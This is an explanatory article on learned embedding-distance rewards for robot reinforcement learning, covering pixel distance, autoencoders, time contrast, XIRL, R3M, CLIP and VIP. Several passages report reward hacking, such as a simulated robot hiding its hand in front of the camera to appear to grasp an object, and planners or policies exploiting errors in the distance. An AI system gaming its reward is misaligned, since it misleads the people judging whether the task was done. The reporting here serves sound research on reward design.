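# Embedding distances as rewards for robots, and how they fail

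## Rewards from camera images: the background

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for what it does. One way to compute the score is to compare the robot's current camera image with a picture of the finished task. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the robot scores higher the closer the two lists are. This score, called a distance reward, requires no sensor on the object and no program written for the task. However, the network's distances are fitted to one collection of images. As the robot gets better at raising its score, it produces images outside that collection, where a small distance may not indicate that the task is closer to being finished.

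Closing a drawer is one task that needs such a score. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) gave this task to a real Franka arm with seven joints. One camera at the edge of the table supplied colour images, and the arm reported its own pose, but nothing measured the drawer's position. The drawer counted as closed once its spring loaded, which a person judged by eye in each test.

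A person can label the results of ten tests by hand, but hardly every state in a training run. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, put a typical run at tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. Engineers have often added instruments instead, and each new task needs its own. Singh and colleagues list accelerometers on doors, motion capture for objects and thermal cameras for liquids. Sometimes a rule about colours is enough. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, had a robot arm reach for a blue patch, and counted success when more than 25% of the gripper camera's pixels were blue. A similar rule would be hard to write for a task such as folding a towel.

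### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training by reward. At each time step t the robot receives an observation o, here a camera image, and chooses an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The rule that chooses the action is the policy, written π and usually a neural network. The action changes the state s, meaning where the arm and the drawer really are, and the robot receives a number r, the reward. One execution of a policy from start to finish is a rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in a rollout:

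r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 that arrives 50 steps from now adds about 0.36 to the return.

A value function estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state. If the only reward is a 1 on success, h steps from now, the value of the present state is γʰ, where γ is the discount factor. In this case, the value function also measures the distance to success in time steps, and several encoders in this field are based on this fact.

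A sparse reward stays at zero until the task succeeds. A dense reward varies along the way, so if the task is to close a drawer, a half-closed drawer earns more than an open one. Sparse rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all failed rollouts get the same total reward, so nothing guides the search until the robot first succeeds by luck. An arm that pushes the drawer nine-tenths shut scores the same as one that never touches it. Ma and colleagues tried a sparse reward on twelve simulated kitchen tasks, and the robot solved none of them, even when the policy received the true state instead of images.

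People still use sparse rewards. *VE2VF* (2026), a method for tasks in which the robot presses or slides parts against each other, takes its reward from a classifier that labels the current state as success or failure. It relies on human demonstrations and corrections for the guidance that this reward lacks. A dense reward could replace much of that human work if its intermediate values are right.

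### Encoders, goal images and embedding distance

An encoder φ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The list φ(o) is the embedding of the image o. A goal image g is a picture of the finished task, and the embedding distance is usually the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists:

d(o, g) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂ = √ Σᵢ (φᵢ(o) − φᵢ(g))²

The encoder of Ma and colleagues converts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The simplest distance reward is −d, where d is the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal. Other formulas use the change in d over a step. For the drawer task, the researchers used the last frames of the successful demonstrations as goal images and averaged their embeddings into one target.

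*GORDON* (2026) still uses the negative distance to an averaged goal embedding as a reward, but its encoder takes a graph of the objects in the scene, while others take the image itself. It adds a classifier for the final part of the task, because several states can be close to the goal embedding and still be failures.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. A picture alone therefore does not define a goal, and the same photograph of a closed drawer can define two different tasks for the robot if two different encoders embed it.

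### Why the distance between raw pixels fails

A camera image is already a list of numbers, so one could compare the two images pixel by pixel without an encoder. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this works. In its simulated task, a policy steers a ball around a wall that blocks three quarters of the arena's middle line, using 64-by-64-pixel images taken from above. In the rollout the paper plots, the ball reached the goal after four seconds and stayed there, wobbling slightly.

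For those four seconds the pixel distance stayed noisy around one level. It fell only when the ball was near the goal, and even at the goal it never reached zero, because no two images matched exactly. As a reward, it would have provided no guidance for most of the journey and no clear indication that the ball had arrived. The learned embedding of Florensa and colleagues did much better on the same rollout. The value computed from it followed γʰ, where h is the number of steps remaining.

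Subtracting a picture of a small ball at its goal position on a plain floor from a picture of the ball elsewhere leaves two blobs, one at the ball's current position and one at its goal position. Until the blobs overlap, moving the ball shifts one of them without changing its size, so the total difference stays flat.

Zhao and colleagues put numbers on the problem with three positions, a, b and c, in a U-shaped maze.

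| Measure of distance | a to b | a to c |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Raw pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 |
| Encoder trained only to reconstruct images | 0.180 | 0.0153 |
| Encoder also trained to predict the effect of actions | 1.092 | 2.255 |

A fourfold difference shrinks to less than 2% when measured in pixels. The third row is more worrying, because an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct images reversed the order and placed the nearer position almost twelve times farther away than the other. Three positions in one maze are only an illustration, but they are enough to show that passing images through a neural network before subtracting them does not by itself correct the distance, and that what the network was trained on matters.

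In manipulation, the robot's own arm adds a further difficulty. Pixel distance weights things by the area they cover, and the arm often covers more than the object. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Know Thyself* that a planner minimising pixel distance often matches the arm's position in the goal image and ignores the object. They also found that pixel distance did not decrease along a trajectory that does lead to the goal. In the drawer example, a robot could collect much of the score by holding its arm where it appears in the photograph, regardless of what the drawer did. Hu and colleagues remove the robot's pixels from the comparison, which is possible because the robot's shape and joint angles are known.

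Pixel distance is a useful reward in some settings. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), a policy had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape. Training on pixel distance left a median error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.59 from an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input), while the paper's own learned goal classifier reached 0.27. A rope covers more of the picture than a ball does, which may be why pixel distance carried some information there. According to the paper, the result is unlikely to transfer to the real world, since pixel distance did poorly in its other experiments, on real images with novel objects. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the reward in their method on a simulated pushing task. The policy learned faster with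 embedding distance than with pixel distance, but pixel distance still led to some learning.

The move from pixels to embeddings sped up around 2018. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) called rewards based purely on pixel errors "meaningless" and proposed using distance to the target image in a learned representation. RIG, from Nair and colleagues, appeared the same year, as did time-contrastive networks, which learn from the order of video frames. These encoders needed images from the robot's own task or something close to it. In 2022 Ma and colleagues trained an encoder on first-person videos of people's daily activities, then used it on robots without training it further.

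### Three ways to use a distance

Ma and colleagues tried the same encoder with three methods of turning distance into behaviour. The methods differ in how far the robot's behaviour departs from recorded data.

Searching over action sequences needs no trained policy. At each step, a planner proposes a set of candidate sequences, works out where each would lead, and favours those that end at a small embedding distance from the goal. Ma and colleagues used 32 candidates of 12 actions each and ran them in the simulator itself. A real robot has no such simulator, so it needs a learned model to predict the outcomes. The planner of Hu and colleagues predicts future images, executes only the first action of the best sequence, and then replans from a new image. The search moves further from the recorded data as the candidate sequences become longer or more numerous.

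In online reinforcement learning, the robot acts with its current policy and receives the distance reward, and the algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. Ma and colleagues allowed 500,000 steps of practice when the arm started near the object and a million when it started farther away. Online learning can take the robot furthest from recorded data, because each new policy gathers the next batch of images and nothing keeps that batch similar to earlier ones.

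Reweighting recorded data involves no practice. The policy imitates the actions in a fixed set of recordings, but steps that earned a high reward count for more. In the version that Ma and colleagues used, called reward-weighted regression, training maximises the average over all recorded steps of

exp(τR) · log π(a | φ(o))

where R is the reward for the step and τ sets how strongly rewards matter. With τ = 0 all steps count equally, and the method is plain imitation. Reweighting stays closest to the recorded data, since training computes the distance only on images that are already in the recordings.

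For the drawer-closing task, the recordings contained 10 successful demonstrations and 20 failures. Plain imitation learned from both alike and closed the drawer in 5 of 10 tests, while the weighted version closed it in all 10. With an older encoder called R3M, weighting raised the count from 1 to 8. Ten tests give rough percentages, but the gain appeared with both encoders, and it came only from separating useful steps from useless ones.

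### Out-of-distribution images and exploitation

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to train the encoder or the reward. The encoder still returns 1,024 numbers for such an image, so the distance can still be calculated, but nothing marks it as unreliable. Nair and colleagues first trained their encoder on images gathered by a policy that moved at random. They warn that an improving policy may reach states absent from those images, where the encodings can be arbitrary, so they kept training the encoder on new images as the robot collected them.

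Value functions learned from recordings have the same problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the subject, treats the gap between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour as the key challenge, and recommends either keeping the policy close to the data or estimating how uncertain the predictions are. According to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), when a policy trained on recordings begins to practise, it enters unfamiliar states where value estimates can be very inaccurate, and the updates that follow can destroy a good initial policy. These are errors in value functions rather than distances, but an encoder is also a network fitted to limited data, and there is no obvious reason for it to do better.

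Exploitation, or reward hacking, means scoring high on the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward was a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of video clips. To address the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. An embedding distance to a goal image is a different kind of reward, but it also relies on a flat picture, so a hand can be in the right place in the picture and at the wrong depth in the room.

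In that case the human judges were fooled too, so exploitation can happen even on familiar images if the reward is wrong for them. Unfamiliar images make it much easier. Singh and colleagues describe how this happens with a success classifier, another reward that is not a distance. The policy reaches states unlike any in the classifier's training set, and the classifier labels them as successes. In their view, only failure examples covering the entire state space would rule this out in advance.

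The most important errors are false positives, meaning high rewards for executions that do not accomplish the task. The robot may miss a useful route if a good state scores too low, but training steers it towards bad states that score too high. Singh and colleagues therefore asked a person to label the states that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, using just 25 to 75 questions per training run. Their reasoning applies equally to a distance, because it assumes only that the policy is trained to improve its score. For example, some images of an open drawer may have embeddings close to φ(g). These images do no harm while the robot stays away from them, but training the policy to reduce the distance pushes it towards them.

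## Training an encoder whose distances follow task progress

An image's distance from the goal image depends on the encoder's training objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Early objectives used signals that came with the images or took little work to collect, such as the pixels themselves, the time of each frame, or a caption, rather than direct measures of task progress. The distance therefore reflects the differences the encoder learned from those signals, and these may or may not correspond to progress.

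### Reconstructing the image

RIG, the 2018 method of Nair and colleagues, trains a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image o into a bell-shaped probability distribution over embeddings z. The decoder takes a random draw from that distribution and tries to redraw the image. Training maximises

E[log p(o | z)] − β · KL(q(z | o) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder redraws the image accurately. The KL term, weighted by β, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from p, a fixed bell curve centred on zero. After training, the centre of q is the embedding φ(o).

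The objective doesn't compare pairs of images, so it affects the distances between them only indirectly. Because the decoder works from a random draw, nearby embeddings have to decode to similar images, and the penalty keeps all embeddings near zero. As a result, images that look alike end up close together, and images that differ over many pixels end up apart. An ordinary autoencoder has neither the random draw nor the penalty, and Nair and colleagues found that its distances often led to no meaningful behaviour.

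This training needs only unlabeled images of the robot's own scene. For simulated pushing, 10,000 images were enough to start with. After about 25,000 steps of practice on a real Sawyer arm, the policy learned to push a puck to the position shown in a goal image. In 15 tests, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used raw pixels for both the policy's input and the reward.

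Like pixel distance, though, the reconstruction term gives the most weight to whatever covers the most area. Suppose the arm covers 2,000 pixels and the puck 50. Misplacing the arm then adds about 40 times as much error as misplacing the puck, so an encoder with a short embedding can reduce its error most by recording the arm precisely and the puck roughly or not at all. Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, found this failure in a simulated task where a gripper had to arrange a rope of seven pearls. They trained a variational autoencoder on 20,000 short videos of random motion and plotted the embedding distance to the goal image along several rollouts. The distance dropped to about zero once the gripper reached its place in the goal image, whatever the shape of the rope. In simulated pushing with two household objects,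 a policy trained on the autoencoder's distance made no significant progress.

These autoencoders were baselines in a paper that proposed a competing method, and RIG did succeed in pushing a puck. RIG may have done better because it kept retraining its autoencoder, and images from an improving policy show more puck movement than images from random motion. Retraining would not help with an object too small to matter to the reconstruction.

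An inverse model predicts which action the robot took between two images, so its encoder can discard whatever the actions do not affect. But the gripper's movement is usually enough to identify the action, and the inverse model that Yu and colleagues tested did no better with the rope. In real-world pushing, it rated early images as close to the goal, which rewarded the robot for doing nothing. Their own encoder, trained so that planning with its distance recovers the actions that led to an image, succeeded at both tasks. Training it requires recorded actions as well as images, so it cannot learn from videos of people.

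### Contrasting moments in time

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used the clock instead. They filmed people pouring with two phones at once, one of them moving freely, and trained the encoder on triplets of frames. The anchor a is any frame. The positive p is the other phone's frame from the same moment. The negative n comes from a different moment in the same recording. The triplet loss is

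L = max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + m)

where the margin m was 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m in squared distance. The following invented example has embeddings of two numbers and, for simplicity, keeps the anchor fixed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: phone 1, cup half full | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
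| Positive: phone 2, same moment | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Negative: phone 1, a second later, cup fuller | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Squared distance, anchor to positive | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Squared distance, anchor to negative | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.44 | 0 |

Before training, the two frames from phone 1 lie close together because they look alike. To lower the loss, the encoder must represent something that the two phones' pictures have in common and that changed within a second, which here is the level in the cup.

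This triplet is used only during training, and it does not require a frame from five seconds later to lie further away than a frame from one second later. A reward depends on that order. In *Visual Task Progress Estimation with Appearance Invariant Embeddings for Robot Control*, Maeda, Väätäinen and Yoshida (2020) expected distances to grow anyway, since frames from further apart in a task also look more different, but they did not test this. Their simulated robot used the embedding only to find the nearest of 16 snapshots of the task, which can work well even if the long distances are in the wrong order.

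Sermanet and colleagues also trained a version for a single camera. The positive frame is within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative frame is more than 0.4 seconds away. This version can train on any ordinary video, but its pairs of frames don't teach the encoder to ignore the camera's position.

They trained the versions on about 11 minutes of pouring and compared them on 30 test recordings. For each frame of one video, they found the frame with the nearest embedding in another video and measured how far apart the two were in the task. The average error was 18.8% with two cameras and 25.8% with one. Picking frames at random gave 28.1%, and features from a standard image classifier did no better than chance, at 29.8%. With the two-camera encoder, nearest neighbours differed in whether the hand touched the container in only 7.8% of cases. The liquid is the point of the task but takes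 up little of the picture, and neighbours differed in whether the receiving cup held any in 31.5% of cases, where chance would give just under half.

The distance was still good enough to train a real robot. A seven-joint KUKA arm had to pour beads into a cup, with a single video of a person pouring as its target. It made ten attempts per round, and after ten rounds it consistently poured most of the beads. With a different demonstration video, this took 20 rounds. The arm failed with the other encoders, including the single-camera version trained on the same footage. This is strong evidence that training with a second camera helps, but only for one task, in which the target video and the robot's camera had different viewpoints.

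The training footage for this experiment came to about an hour, and only a third of it showed people pouring. Another third showed people handling cups in other ways, such as tipping them over, because Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover the events that the robot might encounter. The rest showed robot arms with cups, and they found these clips important for matching the robot's pouring to the person's. Every new task needed its own footage and its own encoder.

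### Aligning videos of the same task

The clock misleads when demonstrators work at different speeds or in different ways. A hand may scoop up five pens at once where a gripper has to carry them one by one. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, therefore trained an encoder to match videos by the stage of the task. The objective, temporal cycle-consistency, works on two videos A and B:

1. Take frame t of video A, with embedding u.
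2. Find its match in B. This is a weighted average of B's embeddings v₁, v₂, …, where frame k has a weight proportional to exp(−‖u − vₖ‖²), so the nearest frames count most.
3. Find the match of that average back in A by the same rule, and compute the average frame number μ to which it leads.
4. The loss is (μ − t)².

If frame 30 of A leads to a point in B that leads back to frame 37, the loss is 7² = 49. This could happen because two stages of the task have similar embeddings, since the hand is empty both before it picks up a pen and after it lets go. Training lowers the loss by moving such frames of A apart and by bringing frames of A and B from the same stage together. The distance between embeddings comes to reflect a difference in stage, regardless of who performs the task or how fast. Nobody has to label which frames correspond, but all the videos must show the same task.

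Zakka and colleagues tested whether such a reward carries over to a new body. In a flat simulated world, sticks of three lengths and a two-armed gripper each had to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. Each body had 1,000 successful demonstrations, and the gripper's took more than twice as long as the longest stick's. The researchers trained the encoder on three of the bodies, then trained a policy for the fourth using distance to the average final embedding as the reward. Across all four held-out bodies, with five runs for each, this worked significantly better than rewards from single-camera time contrast or from a classifier of final frames.

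The policies received the debris positions as numbers, so the embedding was needed only for the reward, not for perception. In another test, an encoder trained on real videos of people pushing an object helped a simulated Sawyer arm learn the task faster than it did with a sparse reward alone. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

All the demonstrations were successes, unlike the footage for the pouring robot. Most images of a failing robot are therefore out-of-distribution to some degree, and the method relies on the encoder to embed them sensibly. In one example plotted in the paper, an arm collided with a drawer instead of opening it, but still earned part of the reward for moving towards it. The paper presents this as a strength of the method, and the partial reward is useful guidance early in training, as long as the robot later earns clearly more for opening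 the drawer than for pressing against it.

### Predicting elapsed time from videos of people

Cycle-consistency needs many videos of one task, while most videos of people show all sorts of tasks. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, used 220,847 short clips of people moving, covering and stacking everyday objects. They trained a network d to predict the number of frames δ between two frames of the same clip, by minimising the sum over all such pairs of

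(d(oₜ, oₜ₊δ) − δ)²

The network takes both images and outputs a learned temporal distance, not an embedding distance, and the result can change if the images are swapped. The researchers also trained an encoder on the same clips with single-camera time contrast, which uses the straight-line distance between embeddings. Neither objective needs task labels, recorded actions or footage of the robot.

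The regression output estimates roughly how long a person would take to get from one image to the other. Its average error was about 1.5 seconds on four-second clips. The order matters more than the absolute time, since a robot moving at half a person's speed passes through the same states in the same sequence. The rank correlation between predicted and true order was 0.67 to 0.71 for the regression models and 0.62 to 0.66 for time contrast. However, time contrast gave the better reward for pushing, and Alakuijala and colleagues concluded that scores on human videos did not predict how well a model would work on the robot.

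Their robot experiments were simulated, and most of them added the learned reward to a sparse one. With only the sparse reward, the arm needed 10 times as many samples to match its performance with time contrast added at pushing, and more than 18 times as many at opening a drawer. With a learned reward alone, the arm learned an easier task, closing a drawer, in 22,000 steps.

The robot failed to learn pushing without the sparse reward. The arm quickly learned to move to its position in the goal image but ignored the puck. Drawer opening had the same problem until the researchers added an intermediate goal image with the gripper at the handle. Encoders trained by reconstruction also failed this way, but pixel counts cannot explain the failure here because this objective does not reconstruct images. Alakuijala and colleagues point out that the parts of a scene that the robot fully controls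 are highly predictive of elapsed time. A hand moves through nearly all of a clip, while the object may move for only part of it, so a network can estimate the time well from the hand alone.

They also tried the reward from time-contrastive networks, which scores how closely the robot matches a demonstration frame by frame. It did poorly even with videos filmed to resemble the robot's scene, because small differences in starting position, cropping or speed kept the robot from matching the corresponding frames. A reward based on a goal image avoids this problem and also lets the robot finish faster than the person did.

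Regressing time has since become a stronger method. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also models the temporal distance between pairs of frames, using videos of robots or people. Its reward led to nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated Meta-World tasks, with 200,000 steps of practice per task, and did better than the dense reward that the benchmark's designers wrote by hand.

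### Adding language to time contrast

If the arm dominates the distance, captions might help, because people describe what happens to objects and seldom mention the position of the forearm. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained on more than 3,500 hours of first-person video from Ego4D, a collection in which each clip has a short description. (This is Suraj Nair; Ashvin Nair led the work on RIG.) Their time-contrast loss takes frames i, j and k in order from one video, and a frame x from another:

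L = −log [ e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,x)) ]

S is the negative distance between two embeddings. The loss pulls the embedding of i towards that of j and pushes it away from those of k and x. Unlike the triplet loss, it has no margin beyond which the pulling and pushing stop. The time between sampled frames also varies, so the loss favours an embedding in which distance grows with time.

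A separate network takes the embeddings of the first frame and a later frame, along with a sentence, and scores how far the change between the frames fulfils the sentence. Training raises the score for later frames and for the correct description. For example, to score "putting the apple on the plate" correctly, the embedding has to record the apple and the plate. Training also penalises the size of the embedding to keep it compact.

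The main experiments used R3M as the input to a policy that imitates demonstrations. The average success rate on 12 simulated tasks was 62.4%, and it fell to 53.2% without the language loss. The drop was largest for a dexterous hand, from 65.0% to 45.6%. The researchers then took a Franka arm to a graduate student's apartment, recorded 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks, and tested each policy ten times.

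| Task | R3M | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 80% | 70% |
| Putting a mask in the dresser | 30% | 10% |
| Putting lettuce in a pan | 60% | 0% |
| Pushing a mug to a goal | 70% | 40% |
| Folding a towel | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 56% | 24% |

None of this tests R3M as a reward, and Nair and colleagues left that question open. A policy can learn through further training to pick out a mug's position from anywhere in the embedding. A straight-line distance has no such training and adds up the differences in all the embedding's numbers, so it reflects the mug's position well only if that position accounts for a large part of the total. The language network does not help either, because the distance between two embeddings does not involve a sentence.

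Alakuijala and colleagues compared R3M with their own time-contrast encoder, which they trained on about 200 hours of video without captions. Distance in R3M's embedding worked less well as a reward for simulated pushing and drawer opening. Solving the tasks fully with R3M also still required the sparse reward. Ma and colleagues trained their encoder, VIP, on the same first-person videos as R3M, but they trained it as a value function, intending from the start to use it for rewards.

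### Comparing images with a sentence

All these methods except the language part of R3M need a picture or video of the finished task. With CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, the goal can be a sentence instead. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. SigLIP, a later model of the same kind, is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not.

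The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If both have length 1, then

‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖² = 2 − 2 cos(φ(o), φ(g))

so the image with the highest cosine is also the one at the smallest distance. Here φ(g) is the embedding of the sentence. The distance means how poorly the sentence would suit the image as a caption. Time and actions play no part in it.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this cosine as the only reward for a simulated humanoid, without training CLIP any further. They specified each pose in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers judged 100 rollouts per pose, counting a rollout as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The humanoid succeeded in every rollout for five of the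 eight poses: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of rollouts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

This humanoid may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The researchers attribute the other two failures to the encoder. A person with crossed arms looks much like a person standing normally, and they suspect that CLIP cannot detect such small differences. Manipulation is likely to be harder still, since it often depends on small objects, which neither pose involves.

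The reward also depended on how realistic the images looked. With the simulator's original colours, kneeling succeeded in 36% of rollouts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Here the out-of-distribution problem existed from the first step, before any policy had improved. Model size mattered even more. Kneeling succeeded in 100% of rollouts with the largest public CLIP model and in 0% with each of three smaller ones. Agreement between the reward and human labels rose smoothly with model size, so the jump in success would have been hard to predict from it.

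Part of the problem is that an image embedding represents the whole scene. Rocamonde and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", to describe the neutral state. They projected the image embedding partly onto the line between the two sentences' embeddings, which shrinks everything unrelated to the change from standing to kneeling. This improved agreement with human labels, especially for small models.

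A caption usually names a finished state. Few people would describe a drawer as 40% closed, so there is little reason to expect the similarity to rise steadily as the drawer closes. Recent work uses the plain CLIP score mainly as a baseline. *CoRe* (2026) trained policies in simulation with several kinds of reward and ran them on a real UR5 arm in five tasks, including opening a drawer and folding cloth. Its own reward, which uses feedback from a vision-language model, did better than the CLIP score on all five. *Reward-Zero* (2026) compares the direct CLIP score with the similarity between the goal sentence and a model's description of the image. Before training any policy on these rewards, it checks on recorded episodes whether they track progress.

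Other recent models output a progress value instead of using a distance. *ProcVLM* (2026) identifies the current stage of the task and works out the remaining steps before giving a value. *DenseReward* (2026) scores each frame between 0 and 1 and learns to lower the score when the robot drops an object. Its training data include synthesised failures.

| Training objective | Data and labels | What a small distance means | Known weakness |
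|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (RIG) | Images of the robot's own scene, no labels | The two pictures look alike overall | The arm outweighs small objects |
| Time contrast (TCN) | Video of one task, preferably from two cameras, no labels | The frames come from nearly the same moment | Separate footage for each task, and the one-camera version failed at pouring |
| Cycle-consistency (XIRL) | Many successful videos of one task, no frame labels | The frames show the same stage | Training contains no failures |
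| Elapsed-time regression | Varied videos of people, no labels | A person would need little time to get from one to the other | Matching the arm's position can be enough |
| Time contrast with language (R3M) | Varied videos of people, with descriptions | The frames are close in time and agree on what captions mention | Better as a policy's input than as a reward |
| Image–caption matching (CLIP) | Captioned images from the web, nothing from the robot | The sentence suits the picture | Misses small differences, and needs realistic images and a large model |

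## VIP: an encoder trained as a value function

If an encoder's distances matched a value function, they could serve directly as a reward. Ma and colleagues used this idea in value-implicit pre-training (VIP). Unlike R3M, VIP needs no captions. It treats each video clip as a record of someone trying to reach the state in its last frame, and trains the embedding distance to act as the value of every earlier frame.

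### From videos of people to a value function

Suppose the person in a clip receives a reward of −1 at every step until the goal frame g appears. If h steps remain, the value of the current frame is

V = −(1 + γ + … + γʰ⁻¹) = −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)

This is the negative of a discounted count of the remaining steps. VIP uses γ = 0.98, so the value is −1 one step before the goal, −9.1 ten steps before it and −31.8 fifty steps before it. It never falls below −50.

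Reinforcement learning normally needs to know which action led from one frame to the next, and a video doesn't record this. Ma and colleagues nevertheless start from a problem that includes the person's unknown actions:

maximise over π: E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ, g)] − KL(dᵖ ‖ dᴰ)

Here dᵖ is the distribution of frames and actions that the policy π would produce, and dᴰ is the distribution in the videos. The KL term keeps the policy close to what people did. The actions drop out in four steps:

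1. Search over the distribution dᵖ instead of the policy. A valid distribution has to balance: the visits to a frame must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other frames.
2. Give each frame's balance condition a multiplier V(o, g), the standard technique for optimising under constraints. These multipliers play the role of the value function.
3. Solve for the best dᵖ. With a KL penalty this has an exact solution, which leaves the logarithm of an average over the videos.
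4. Find the V that minimises what remains, called the dual problem:

(1 − γ) E[V(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′, g) − V(o, g))]

In this expression, o₀ is the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames. An action affects the expression only through the frame that follows it, so if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the next frame of the video contains everything the formula needs. This assumption is strong for household video, where much of the scene is out of view, but it allows training without action labels.

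The quantity inside the exponential is the temporal-difference error. For the true value function, this error is zero at every step of a shortest path, because the value of each frame equals the one-step reward plus the discounted value of the next frame.

### The loss

Most methods would now train a separate network to output V. VIP instead sets

V(o, g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂ = −d(o, g)

so the encoder is the only network, and the value function is implicit in its distances. The released code minimises

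L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′, g) − d(o, g))]

The paper prints the two distances in the exponent with opposite signs, which would make it a very different loss.

The term on the left pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last one. This reverses ordinary time contrast, which pulls together frames that are close in time. With γ = 0.98, this term has a weight of only 0.02.

The term on the right keeps the frames in between from collapsing onto the goal. The more the distance at o exceeds γ times the distance at o′, the smaller this term is. An average of exponentials depends mostly on its largest entries, so training has the most effect on the steps where the distance drops least, which tends to even out the progress along a clip. If the excess is the same amount c at every step, working backwards from the goal gives a distance of c(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ) with h steps to go,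 which is c times the discounted step count.

The 1 in the exponent is the reward of −1 with its sign changed. Every sampled frame o comes before the goal, so this number is constant and adds exactly 1 to the loss whatever the encoder does. The reward therefore does not affect training, and nothing else in the formula requires c to be 1.

Ma and colleagues trained on about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames, or 4.3 million frames. They drew a random stretch from each clip and treated its first frame as the start and its last as the goal, so the goal could be any moment, not only a finished task. They also added three pairs of neighbouring frames from other videos to each average on the right. The code's loss pushes these unrelated frames away from the goal.

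### Planning in a simulated kitchen

The main simulated tests used 12 kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras. Each encoder had three runs per task and camera, or 108 in total. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration. In the easier version, the gripper started near the object and had 50 steps, while in the harder version it started above the edge of the stove and had 100 steps.

With the planner that compares 32 candidate sequences at a time, VIP succeeded in about 30% of runs. It did much better than R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on ordinary photographs, and was the only one to make real progress from the harder start. When Ma and colleagues gave the planner more candidates, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, while the strongest of the other encoders, R3M and an image classifier, often did worse.

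A larger search can only find sequences that score as well or better on the reward. If the score improves and the success rate falls, the planner is probably exploiting errors in the distance. Wrong predictions can't explain the drop here, because the planner tried its candidates in the simulator itself. Planning with VIP brought both the arm and the object closer to their positions in the goal image, whereas planning with several of the other encoders moved the arm further away on average, which also suggests that the planner was exploiting errors.

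VIP's rise to 44% is only partly reassuring, because it covers a limited range of search budgets and most runs still failed at the largest budget. A reward can have errors that only a larger search would find.

Several further tests help to separate the loss from other explanations. Two standard objectives without any notion of a goal, trained on the same videos of people, still did much worse than VIP, so the videos alone are not responsible. One of them, a masked autoencoder (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image), did improve with more search, but stayed far below VIP. Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder to minimise the squared temporal-difference error:

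(−1 + d(o, g) − γd(o′, g))²

This simpler value-based loss beat all the older encoders from the easier start but did much worse than VIP from the harder one. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the simpler loss not pulling the embeddings of the first and last frames together.

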